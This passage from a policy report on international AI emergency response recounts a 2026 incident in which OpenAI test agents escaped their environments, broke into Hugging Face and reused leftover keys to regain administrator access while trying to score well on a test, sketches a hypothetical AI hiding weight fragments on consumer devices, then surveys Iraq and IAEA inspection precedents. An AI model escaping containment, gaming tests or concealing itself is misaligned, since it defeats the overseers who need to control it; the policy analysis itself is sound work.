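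This is an improvement on July, but the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. On 19 July the order took more than five hours to come, and after the June alert staff decided not to give one. The system also belongs to OpenAI, so a foreign government or an international team that wanted to use it would have to persuade the company, or persuade the US government to compel it.

The European Commission may be the nearest thing to an outside authority over American AI companies, because those companies want to sell in the European Union. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI stopped the July tests. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported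 in August.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, perhaps before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing beyond its reach. If they are right, the Commission could block the sale of a finished product but could do nothing about the experiment that went wrong. Even if they are wrong, an investigation five months later can only punish the companies and help prevent future incidents, because it comes too late to intervene.

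### Shutdown powers proposed in November

American lawmakers have since proposed explicit emergency powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* compares three proposals, none of them yet law:

- California's recommendations of 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Companies would also need verified containment procedures.
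- The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives outlined the next day, would create a federal power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".
- A revised FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses. It would reportedly also guarantee independent reviewers a place inside the companies.

Deciding what counts as an "emergency" or "serious and immediate danger" requires judgement, and the published summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough. A month earlier, in the legal publication Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) had similarly argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was dangerously unclear who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The November proposals somewhat clarify who would act but do little to clarify when.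 In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophe could make officials' use of emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened. The June shutdown makes that warning somewhat more credible.

Bureau of AI suggests a more concrete trigger, with companies escalating an incident when they observe specific events, such as a model acting outside its test environment or producing deceptive output. OpenAI's agents met the first condition in May. But models often cheat in training and testing, so a government that ordered a halt every time would stop a great deal of harmless work. It would be more sensible to start an immediate outside review after such an event, and to order a shutdown only on evidence that the developer had lost control or would not act.

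### What responders could do to a system out of control

At present, responders depend heavily on the developer to tell them that something is wrong. In their RAND study, Somani and colleagues found that detection rests on companies' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders, and that models may behave differently when tested. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. The study recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and regularly practise escalating an incident. It also suggests that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems.

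The next step depends on whether the AI system is resisting human control. Gruetzemacher calls an incident adversarial when a system intentionally works against human control, and accidental when people lose control because of interactions between systems or people's dependence on them. In an accidental incident, for example, trading or logistics systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene.

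Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents: automatic cut-offs set up in advance and designed to reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading, and nuclear reactors have similar automatic shutdowns. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. The response to an adversarial system should instead escalate in deliberate steps, with no quick reset.

The measures fall into three classes:

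| Class | Against an adversarial system | Against an accident | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating the system | Automatic kill switches; human approval at set points | At most about one data centre |
| 1 | Cutting networks; denying computing power; a joint international response | National emergency shutdowns; splitting networks | Serious damage to services people rely on |
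| 2 | Shutting down electricity and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns across countries | Catastrophic, possibly affecting billions |

The July incident belongs in class 0. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the jobs. Their behaviour was adversarial because they worked against its controls, although their aim was to score well on a test. The incident also shows why containment is not enough. OpenAI rebuilt its package store on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

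An AI system could do this on purpose. Gruetzemacher describes one that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once people are less vigilant. Nobody has seen this happen, and it would require considerable skill and planning. If it happened, responders would have to search millions of devices or leave networks disconnected for a long time.

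Gruetzemacher expects costs to rise sharply once an incident spreads beyond a single data centre. A system that has escaped one site is unlikely to have spread to only two or three others, so responders may have to disrupt whole networks without knowing where it is. Class 1 measures also work only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examines three options that might remain if a hostile AI had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI to fight the rogue one. In principle, a government could attempt any of them alone and at short notice. According to a summary of the study in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025),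 none is reliable and each risks severe collateral damage.

Specialised AI sounds like the least destructive option. Of two hypothetical versions, one would find and delete the rogue system, and the other would multiply quickly and compete with it for computing power. Gruetzemacher thinks the first would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which could leave responders with two dangerous systems.

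The other options would do enormous harm, because a long loss of electricity or communications would disrupt hospitals, water and food supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve class 2 measures for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future, and would require very strong verification and approval at the highest political level. But there might be little time for verification in such a case, so he proposes strengthening food, medicine and power supplies now. An emergency shutdown would then do less harm, and leaders would be more willing to order one.

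### What an outside team could have added

In July an outside team would have been most useful as a go-between. From 16 to 20 July Hugging Face was looking for an unknown attacker while the company responsible didn't know it was involved. Once the two companies compared stolen credentials, they made the connection within a day. A team that both trusted could have asked every major AI developer to check its logs as soon as Hugging Face raised the alarm. It could also have warned other governments and later investigated events from May onward, setting its own dates for the period under review.

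A global response team could not have protected Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June, so the team would have had nothing to act on unless the law had required OpenAI to report them. During the break-in, it would not have known where to go, and the agents would have obtained what they were after before it could set out. Its specialists could not have ended the tests faster than the engineers who ran them. At most, they might have insisted on stopping sooner, but only with access to OpenAI's monitoring before the incident and the legal right to order a stop.

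In June the Commerce Department lacked an independent second opinion on Amazon's findings. Outside specialists could have tried to reproduce the findings over the weekend, told the department how serious they were, and suggested a narrower fix. If the specialists had confirmed the danger, they could have explained it to the allied governments whose citizens had lost access. Otherwise, the models might have been back within days.

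The team could not have made the US government wait for that opinion or accept it. The United States was both the host state and the authority giving the order, and it could have refused to share the evidence on national security grounds. The opposite case, in which foreign specialists concluded that an American model was dangerous and the US government disagreed, would have been worse. The specialists could have published their findings but could not have turned the model off.

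## Disarming Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspectors with the power to destroy

After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors in Iraq could choose a site, enter it and order the destruction of what they found there, whether or not the government agreed. Outside specialists would have lacked these powers in the AI emergencies of 2026. The inspections are the closest precedent for a Global Response Team. The inspectors got rid of most of Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and long-range missile programmes, but the work took years longer than planned, and the United States still went to war in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed.

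### The terms of the ceasefire

A coalition led by the United States had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a formal ceasefire under Chapter VII. Iraq had to accept, unconditionally, the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the related plants and laboratories. Similar terms covered nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted on 6 April, but it did so under threat, because the ceasefire depended on its acceptance and an embargo on its exports would last until the Council agreed that disarmament was complete.

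The three verbs let inspectors choose a remedy. They could blow up a weapons plant or fly nuclear fuel out of the country. At a vaccine factory that had made botulinum toxin, they disabled the air-handling system but left the building standing, because Iraq had originally built it to make vaccines for livestock. A response team would want the same choice, since most data centres and biology laboratories also have legitimate uses.

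The Council acted in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and its earlier use of chemical weapons. It did not have to show that any particular laboratory was dangerous, and once the resolution was in force, inspectors could search a building on suspicion alone.

The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme through a new Action Team, though UNSCOM could add nuclear sites to the list of sites to inspect. An exchange of letters with Iraq in May settled the immunities of UNSCOM's staff.

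The Action Team started on 15 April with six people and an empty office. Its first 35 inspectors reached Iraq on 14 May, nearly six weeks after the resolution. UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June and its first missile inspection on 30 June, and its biologists did not arrive until August. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992) says the IAEA started sooner because its inspectors had already worked together in an established organisation. Thorne belonged to the Action Team and may be slightly biased, but the dates support his account.

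The delay gave Iraq time to clean up its biological weapons sites. Iraq later admitted that it had begun the cleanup in June 1991 and finished in August, just before the biologists came. UNMOVIC, the commission that eventually replaced UNSCOM, reports the admission in its history *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). The lost time is one of the strongest arguments from these cases for keeping a team ready in advance.

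### Wider access, and Iraq's objections

Before the war, IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year under ordinary safeguards. They saw little more than a quarter of the site. In June 1991, acting on intelligence from governments, the Action Team went looking for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets. Soldiers kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment had gone.

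The inspectors next arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued with them at the gate, two of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, although the Iraqis fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium. It also turned out to have nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

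The UN Security Council responded by spelling out the inspectors' rights. *Resolution 707* (1991), adopted unanimously in August, demanded that Iraq give them "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any place, record or vehicle, and let them fly anywhere over the country. In October, *Security Council resolution 715* (1991) approved plans for long-term monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding its programmes, and confirmed UNSCOM's right to choose further sites to inspect. The monitoring covered civilian factories and laboratories as well as military ones.

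Iraq's ambassador called this "a new type of occupation" in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991). He complained that UNSCOM could revise the plan's detailed annexes just by informing the Council, and that Iraqi scientists would need UNSCOM's permission to study diseases not found in Iraq. The British and American ambassadors replied that Iraq had brought this on itself by hiding things. They were right about Iraq, but his complaint about open-ended powers had some merit, and a biology institute or AI company under permanent inspection would surely make it too. Iraq refused to accept the monitoring plans until November 1993.

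Routine monitoring then caused surprisingly little trouble. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, explained why in *Shifting Priorities*, an interview with Scoblic and Rice (2000). Inspectors returned to factories they knew, checked the machines and records against their lists, and asked about missing engineers. Confrontations occurred when they searched for things Iraq had not declared.

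### Four days in a car park

The most famous of those confrontations began in September 1991. Acting on an intelligence tip, 44 inspectors led by David Kay, an American, searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found the records of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took back some of the papers. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, armed guards would not let them leave the car park with it.

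The team slept in cars and buses from 24 to 28 September while television stations broadcast the siege around the world and Kay gave interviews by mobile phone. The president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action, and the foreign ministers of all five permanent members condemned the obstruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reported that the soldiers withdrew after Kay agreed to give Iraq an inventory and copies of the documents.

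The inspectors left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). A progress report among the papers described work on an implosion bomb. The documents also identified Al Atheer, a research centre about 40 miles south of Baghdad, as the hub of the programme. The Associated Press' *U.N. Inspectors Find Secret Iraqi Center* noted that allied intelligence had missed the site's importance and that the coalition had only lightly bombed it during the six-week air campaign.

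The team's right to the documents under Resolution 707 was not enough to get it out of the car park. Iraq let the team go because five governments that rarely agreed all wanted it released, and because some of them had just shown that they would bomb Iraq.

### Al Hakam

In 1991 Iraq first told inspectors that it had no biological weapons programme, then said in August that it had done some defensive research. That same year UNSCOM first visited Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq had built it to produce biological weapons but had since converted it to make yeast for animal feed and a bacterial insecticide. The inspectors noticed that the equipment could serve either purpose, but had no proof of what it had been used for. The plant kept operating and expanded over the next four years.

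UNSCOM eventually caught Iraq by checking its purchases. In autumn 1994 its staff compared the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had bought with what they could find. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth media, but inspectors found only 22 tonnes unused. Iraq said its hospitals had used the other 20 tonnes for diagnosis, but the hospitals had no use for that much, or for those types. Israel reportedly supplied some of the sales records, according to the news agency JTA.

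On 1 July 1995, after the inspectors' accounting had exposed its original lie, Iraq admitted making biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. His defection prompted a fuller confession ten days later, when officials in Baghdad told Ekeus that they had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They blamed Kamel for hiding this, and UNSCOM collected a large cache of documents from a chicken farm said to be his.

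Iraq's government had hoped that progress with the inspectors would end the embargo. *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995) reported at the time that the Council had apparently put off any thought of lifting it. It is hard to see what else the Council could have done with a government that had lied for four years. Still, a team that wants confessions has to make honesty worthwhile, and Iraq got no immediate benefit from its admission in July 1995.

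The demolition of Al Hakam took just over a month in May and June 1996, and nobody was hurt. A United Nations (1996) press release describes about twenty large buildings over an area of three by six kilometres. Iraqi workers levelled them with several tonnes of explosives while 20 specialists from seven countries supervised. The workers also smashed the weapons equipment and set it in concrete. They left the roads intact so that inspectors could come back and check.

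The destruction was orderly, and Iraq did most of the work. But it came nearly five years after inspectors first visited the plant and almost a year after Iraq's confession.

### What the inspectors destroyed

The totals below come mainly from UNSCOM (1998) and UNMOVIC's history. For the nuclear programme, the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, counted the buildings, and the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* records the removal of the material.

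| Programme | Destroyed or removed under supervision |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 48 operational long-range missiles, 6 mobile launchers, 28 operational launch pads and 30 chemical warheads |
| Chemical | 38,537 filled and empty munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent, more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients and 426 pieces of production equipment |
| Biological | All of Al Hakam, equipment from three other sites and about 28 tons of growth media and ingredients |
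| Nuclear | 16 buildings, and all declared weapons-grade material |

In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had hidden weapons from the inspectors and said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), these included about two-thirds of Iraq's operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

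Iraq's secret destruction of weapons showed why Resolution 687 required international supervision. Iraq had few records to support its account, and part of the account was false. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when the true figure was 83. Iraq had inflated the number to conceal that it was making its own missile engines. After that, inspectors had no good reason to believe the rest of its account, even though most of it turned out to be true.

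### The collapse of access

By 1996 Iraq was holding inspectors at the gates of some sites for up to 17 hours. UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for places that Iraq called sensitive. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one such site filmed people burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. In October Iraq ordered American staff to leave. Most of the team withdrew in November and returned about a week later, after Russia negotiated a deal.

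Iraq also closed eight "presidential sites" to inspectors. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and got them reopened under another set of special procedures. The inspectors completed their first visits by 4 April, after Iraq had had months to remove anything it wanted to hide.

The Council had reacted more strongly in the early years. In January 1993, when Iraq stopped UNSCOM from using its own aircraft, the Council declared a "material breach" of the ceasefire terms. American, British and French aircraft bombed southern Iraq, and Iraq allowed the flights to resume. Saiontz, in *A Chronology of Diminishing Response*, found that the Council stopped using that phrase for later obstruction. It kept condemning Iraq, but Iraq could see that Russia, China and France increasingly wanted the embargo lifted.

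Iraq suspended cooperation again in the summer of 1998. On 16 December, after Ekeus's Australian successor, Richard Butler, reported continuing obstruction, the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq without a new Council decision. Butler had withdrawn his staff for their safety, and FAIR, an American press monitoring group, has corrected newspapers on this point more than once. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) concluded that the bombing had ended UNSCOM. No inspector searched Iraq for weapons on the Council's behalf for almost four years.

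### American spies in the inspection teams

Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that some of them were.

In the first of two operations, UNSCOM inspectors carried commercial radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi security forces that were hiding weapons from them. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that inspectors passed the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this, and it served their mandate, although the same forces also guarded Saddam Hussein. According to Scott Ritter, a former inspector, the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998.

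The second operation is much harder to defend. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside to intercept Iraqi military messages unrelated to banned weapons. Washington did not tell Ekeus or Butler, though the CIA reportedly informed their American deputy.

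Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials, and the government would neither confirm nor deny the second operation. Ekeus doubted at the time that it had taken place, because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have noticed extra antennas. The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors* reported that by 2002 he was accusing the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections, including to track Saddam Hussein's movements.

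UNSCOM was vulnerable to spying because governments lent it most of its staff. Ekeus defended the loans as a cheap way to get good people without building a permanent bureaucracy. Davis and Kay, both former inspectors, wrote that the chemical, biological and missile teams were mainly serving military personnel. UNSCOM also needed secret intelligence from governments, without which it would not have found the calutrons or the papers in Baghdad. A team inspecting AI companies would depend on outsiders in a similar way, and the companies' model weights would tempt spies far more than Iraqi troop movements did.

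### UNMOVIC and the return to Iraq

In December 1999, Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Its staff were UN employees, whom Article 100 of the Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a panel set up by the Security Council earlier that year had recommended using UN employees where possible. The change could not stop a determined intelligence service, but inspectors no longer worked for governments that wanted information about Iraq.

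The funding changed less. UNSCOM drew its money first from frozen Iraqi assets and later from Iraqi oil revenue, and UNMOVIC was to rely on oil revenue alone. Because Iraq paid, the inspectors did not have to ask member states for money, but this arrangement works only when someone else controls the inspected country's income.

France, Russia and China abstained on Resolution 1284, and Iraq ignored it for nearly three years, giving way only when the United States was preparing to invade. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a final opportunity to comply. UNMOVIC was at work in the country by 27 November, 19 days later. It started far more quickly than UNSCOM had in 1991 because it already had a trained staff and its predecessor's files.

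In under four months UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of about 65 Al Samoud missiles, which could fly farther than the 150-kilometre limit. It found few other banned items. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard agent and eight pieces of chemical equipment that UNMOVIC condemned but did not have time to destroy. Inspectors found no banned activity at the old biological sites.

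The team was also beginning to confirm Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its biological bombs in 1991. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 of them at one site, and excavations there had accounted for 128. UNMOVIC left Iraq on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion.

An American-led search of the occupied country then found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which carried out the search, also reported that Iraq had hidden its biological programme from UNSCOM for nearly five years. In 2000, Ekeus had told Scoblic and Rice that he believed Iraq had no large quantities of weapons but wanted to be able to restart production, which was close to the truth. The inspections had worked better than almost anyone in Washington believed, but they did not prevent the war.

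### Why it worked, and where it would not

Iraq submitted to all this because it had just lost a war. The coalition had wrecked its army and many of the sites, and its government needed the ceasefire. Inspectors could not get into data centres in the United States or China this way, because nobody is going to defeat either country in a war to inspect them.

The embargo kept Iraq more or less cooperative after the shock of defeat wore off. Ekeus thought sanctions had sustained his operation for almost all the time it ran. They worked because Iraq depended on selling oil and its customers could refuse to buy it. They also hurt ordinary Iraqis, and two senior UN officials resigned over this in February 2000, although Ekeus blamed Saddam Hussein for taking years to accept an oil-for-food scheme. A small country that imports all its AI chips might be open to similar pressure. It would probably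 be harder to apply to the United States, which designs most of the best chips, or to China, which is too important to world trade for an embargo to hold for long.

In 1991, all five permanent members of the Security Council could support the inspectors in Iraq with little sacrifice, because none of them was the target. Even so, they stayed united for only a few years. The United States or China would veto a resolution to send a team into one of its own laboratories.

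Iraq also gave way when it expected to be bombed, as in 1991, 1993 and 2002. The same threat against a nuclear power would be either a bluff or reckless. Even in Iraq, the threat hindered the inspectors as well as helping them, because the governments that supplied the force also decided when to use it. In 1998 and 2003 they attacked before the inspectors had finished their work.

A team facing a major AI power would therefore lack all four advantages. It might have some of them against a smaller state with a dangerous laboratory or an illicit data centre, provided the United States and China both wanted to stop that state.

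Some of UNSCOM's methods would carry over more easily than its powers. Inspectors could compare a country's purchases of AI chips with the chips they find, as UNSCOM did with growth media. Proving that a government had deleted every copy of a dangerous model would be harder than accounting for Iraq's bombs, which inspectors could dig up.

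## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection and emergency assistance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, inspects nuclear programmes and helps governments cope with nuclear accidents. In both roles it ordinarily depends on the state's consent. In Iraq, however, its inspectors could destroy equipment because the Security Council had ordered it.

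The IAEA is also the body that people most often want to copy for AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and restrict their use. The real IAEA has only the two lowest of the five levels of power, which are help on request and inspection.

### How safeguards work

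The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council. Every other state in the treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material in the country. The government declares its material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check these accounts by weighing containers, taking samples, fixing seals and leaving cameras running.

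The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

The rules allow several kinds of visit:

| Visit | Purpose | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | To check declared material | 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent; otherwise a week |
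| Complementary access, under the Additional Protocol | To look for undeclared material or work | 24 hours, or two hours at a site where inspectors are already working |
| Special inspection | To fill a gap left by the state's own information | As soon as possible after consulting the state, which must agree to any extra access |

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to Iraq's hidden weapons programme. It is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. They must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site. Elsewhere in the country they can ask to take environmental samples, but a state that cannot let them in only has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them some other way.

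A special inspection is the agency's strongest tool. If a government refuses one, the agency's Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent, and demand it. If the government still refuses, the Board can report the refusal to the Security Council.

The Board consists of 35 states. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and that the agency's members elect the other 22. The Board decides most questions by majority, and no state has a veto. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who reports them to the Board. The Board can cut off technical help, and the agency's statute requires it to report non-compliance to the Security Council. It can also recommend suspending a state's membership rights, but the suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference,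 where every member has a seat. Only the Security Council, where the veto applies, can impose sanctions or authorise force.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and the laboratory results contradicted this account.

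The method estimates when plutonium was separated. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes the americium that has built up. If R is the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is about 14 × log₂(1 + R) years, so a ratio of one to ten means about two years. North Korea's samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste it had supposedly come from, so there had to be more waste somewhere, and probably more plutonium, though the samples could not show how much.

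American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had tried to disguise. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unconnected with nuclear work. The IAEA's Board backed Blix on 25 February and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires only three months' notice. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, 51 days after Blix's demand.

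The Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, on which China and Pakistan abstained. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors, but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements that would have revealed how much plutonium it had produced.

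An agreement with the United States ended the crisis that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for regular deliveries of fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA staff monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. It left the NPT the following month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency never inspected the two sites.

The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months, using tiny samples and one government's photographs. But no country was willing to enforce the demand that followed, and an American offer got the programme frozen for eight years. The IAEA has not pressed for a special inspection against a government's wishes since, even in Syria, where it concluded in 2011 that a building Israel had bombed four years earlier was very likely a secret reactor.

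### Iran before and after the strikes

The same route had more effect on Iran, at least for a while. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions when it refused. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Reaching this deal took nine years and required the agreement of all five permanent members. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then gradually reduced its compliance. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

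The present dispute with Iran began over old uranium traces. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, found that Iran had not credibly explained nuclear material and activities at three undeclared locations. These locations were part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

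The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had in fact told the Board on the day the attacks began that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but his statement did not stop the attacks.

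Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in September 2025 on steps to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but to none of the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that early in 2026 commercial satellite pictures showed regular traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to look inside and Iran refused. Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped. They resumed on 1 June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power station.

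Later that month Grossi said that a deal between the United States and Iran would give inspectors access, although Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said that no access was planned, as Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but have still not seen any of the bombed sites.

Meanwhile, the Board repeatedly put off its duty to report Iran to the Security Council in the hope that Iran would change course, according to a joint American, British, French and German statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA Board told Iran that it could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, but again did not refer it to the Council. The Board voted for a referral on 9 September, nearly fifteen months after finding Iran non-compliant. The vote was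 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against but had no veto.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. The day after the referral, Russia's ambassador told the Council that Moscow would not allow sanctions to be reimposed "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Members also disagree about whether the old sanctions are in force. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, Britain insisted that they had returned in September 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 deal. Russia and China dispute that the sanctions have returned.

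In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working in June 2025.

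The IAEA does not know how much of Iran's highly enriched uranium remains or where it is. Just before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The IAEA had verified all but eight kilograms of the stock. It should check the stock monthly but has not done so for seventeen months. It also does not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, because its visit was due on the day the bombing began.

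The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they left inspectors knowing far less about the most dangerous material. A response team that could both inspect sites and call for airstrikes would face the same problem. Inspection depends on a government telling outsiders what it has and where, and a government that expects an attack will see its declaration as a list of targets. The MIRI draft treaty would have countries register their AI chips while allowing other members to bomb data centres. Iran's conduct since June 2025 suggests that some governments would stop updating the register as soon as they felt threatened.

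### Help after a nuclear accident

The agency's emergency role grew out of the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments drafted two treaties that summer and adopted both on 26 September.

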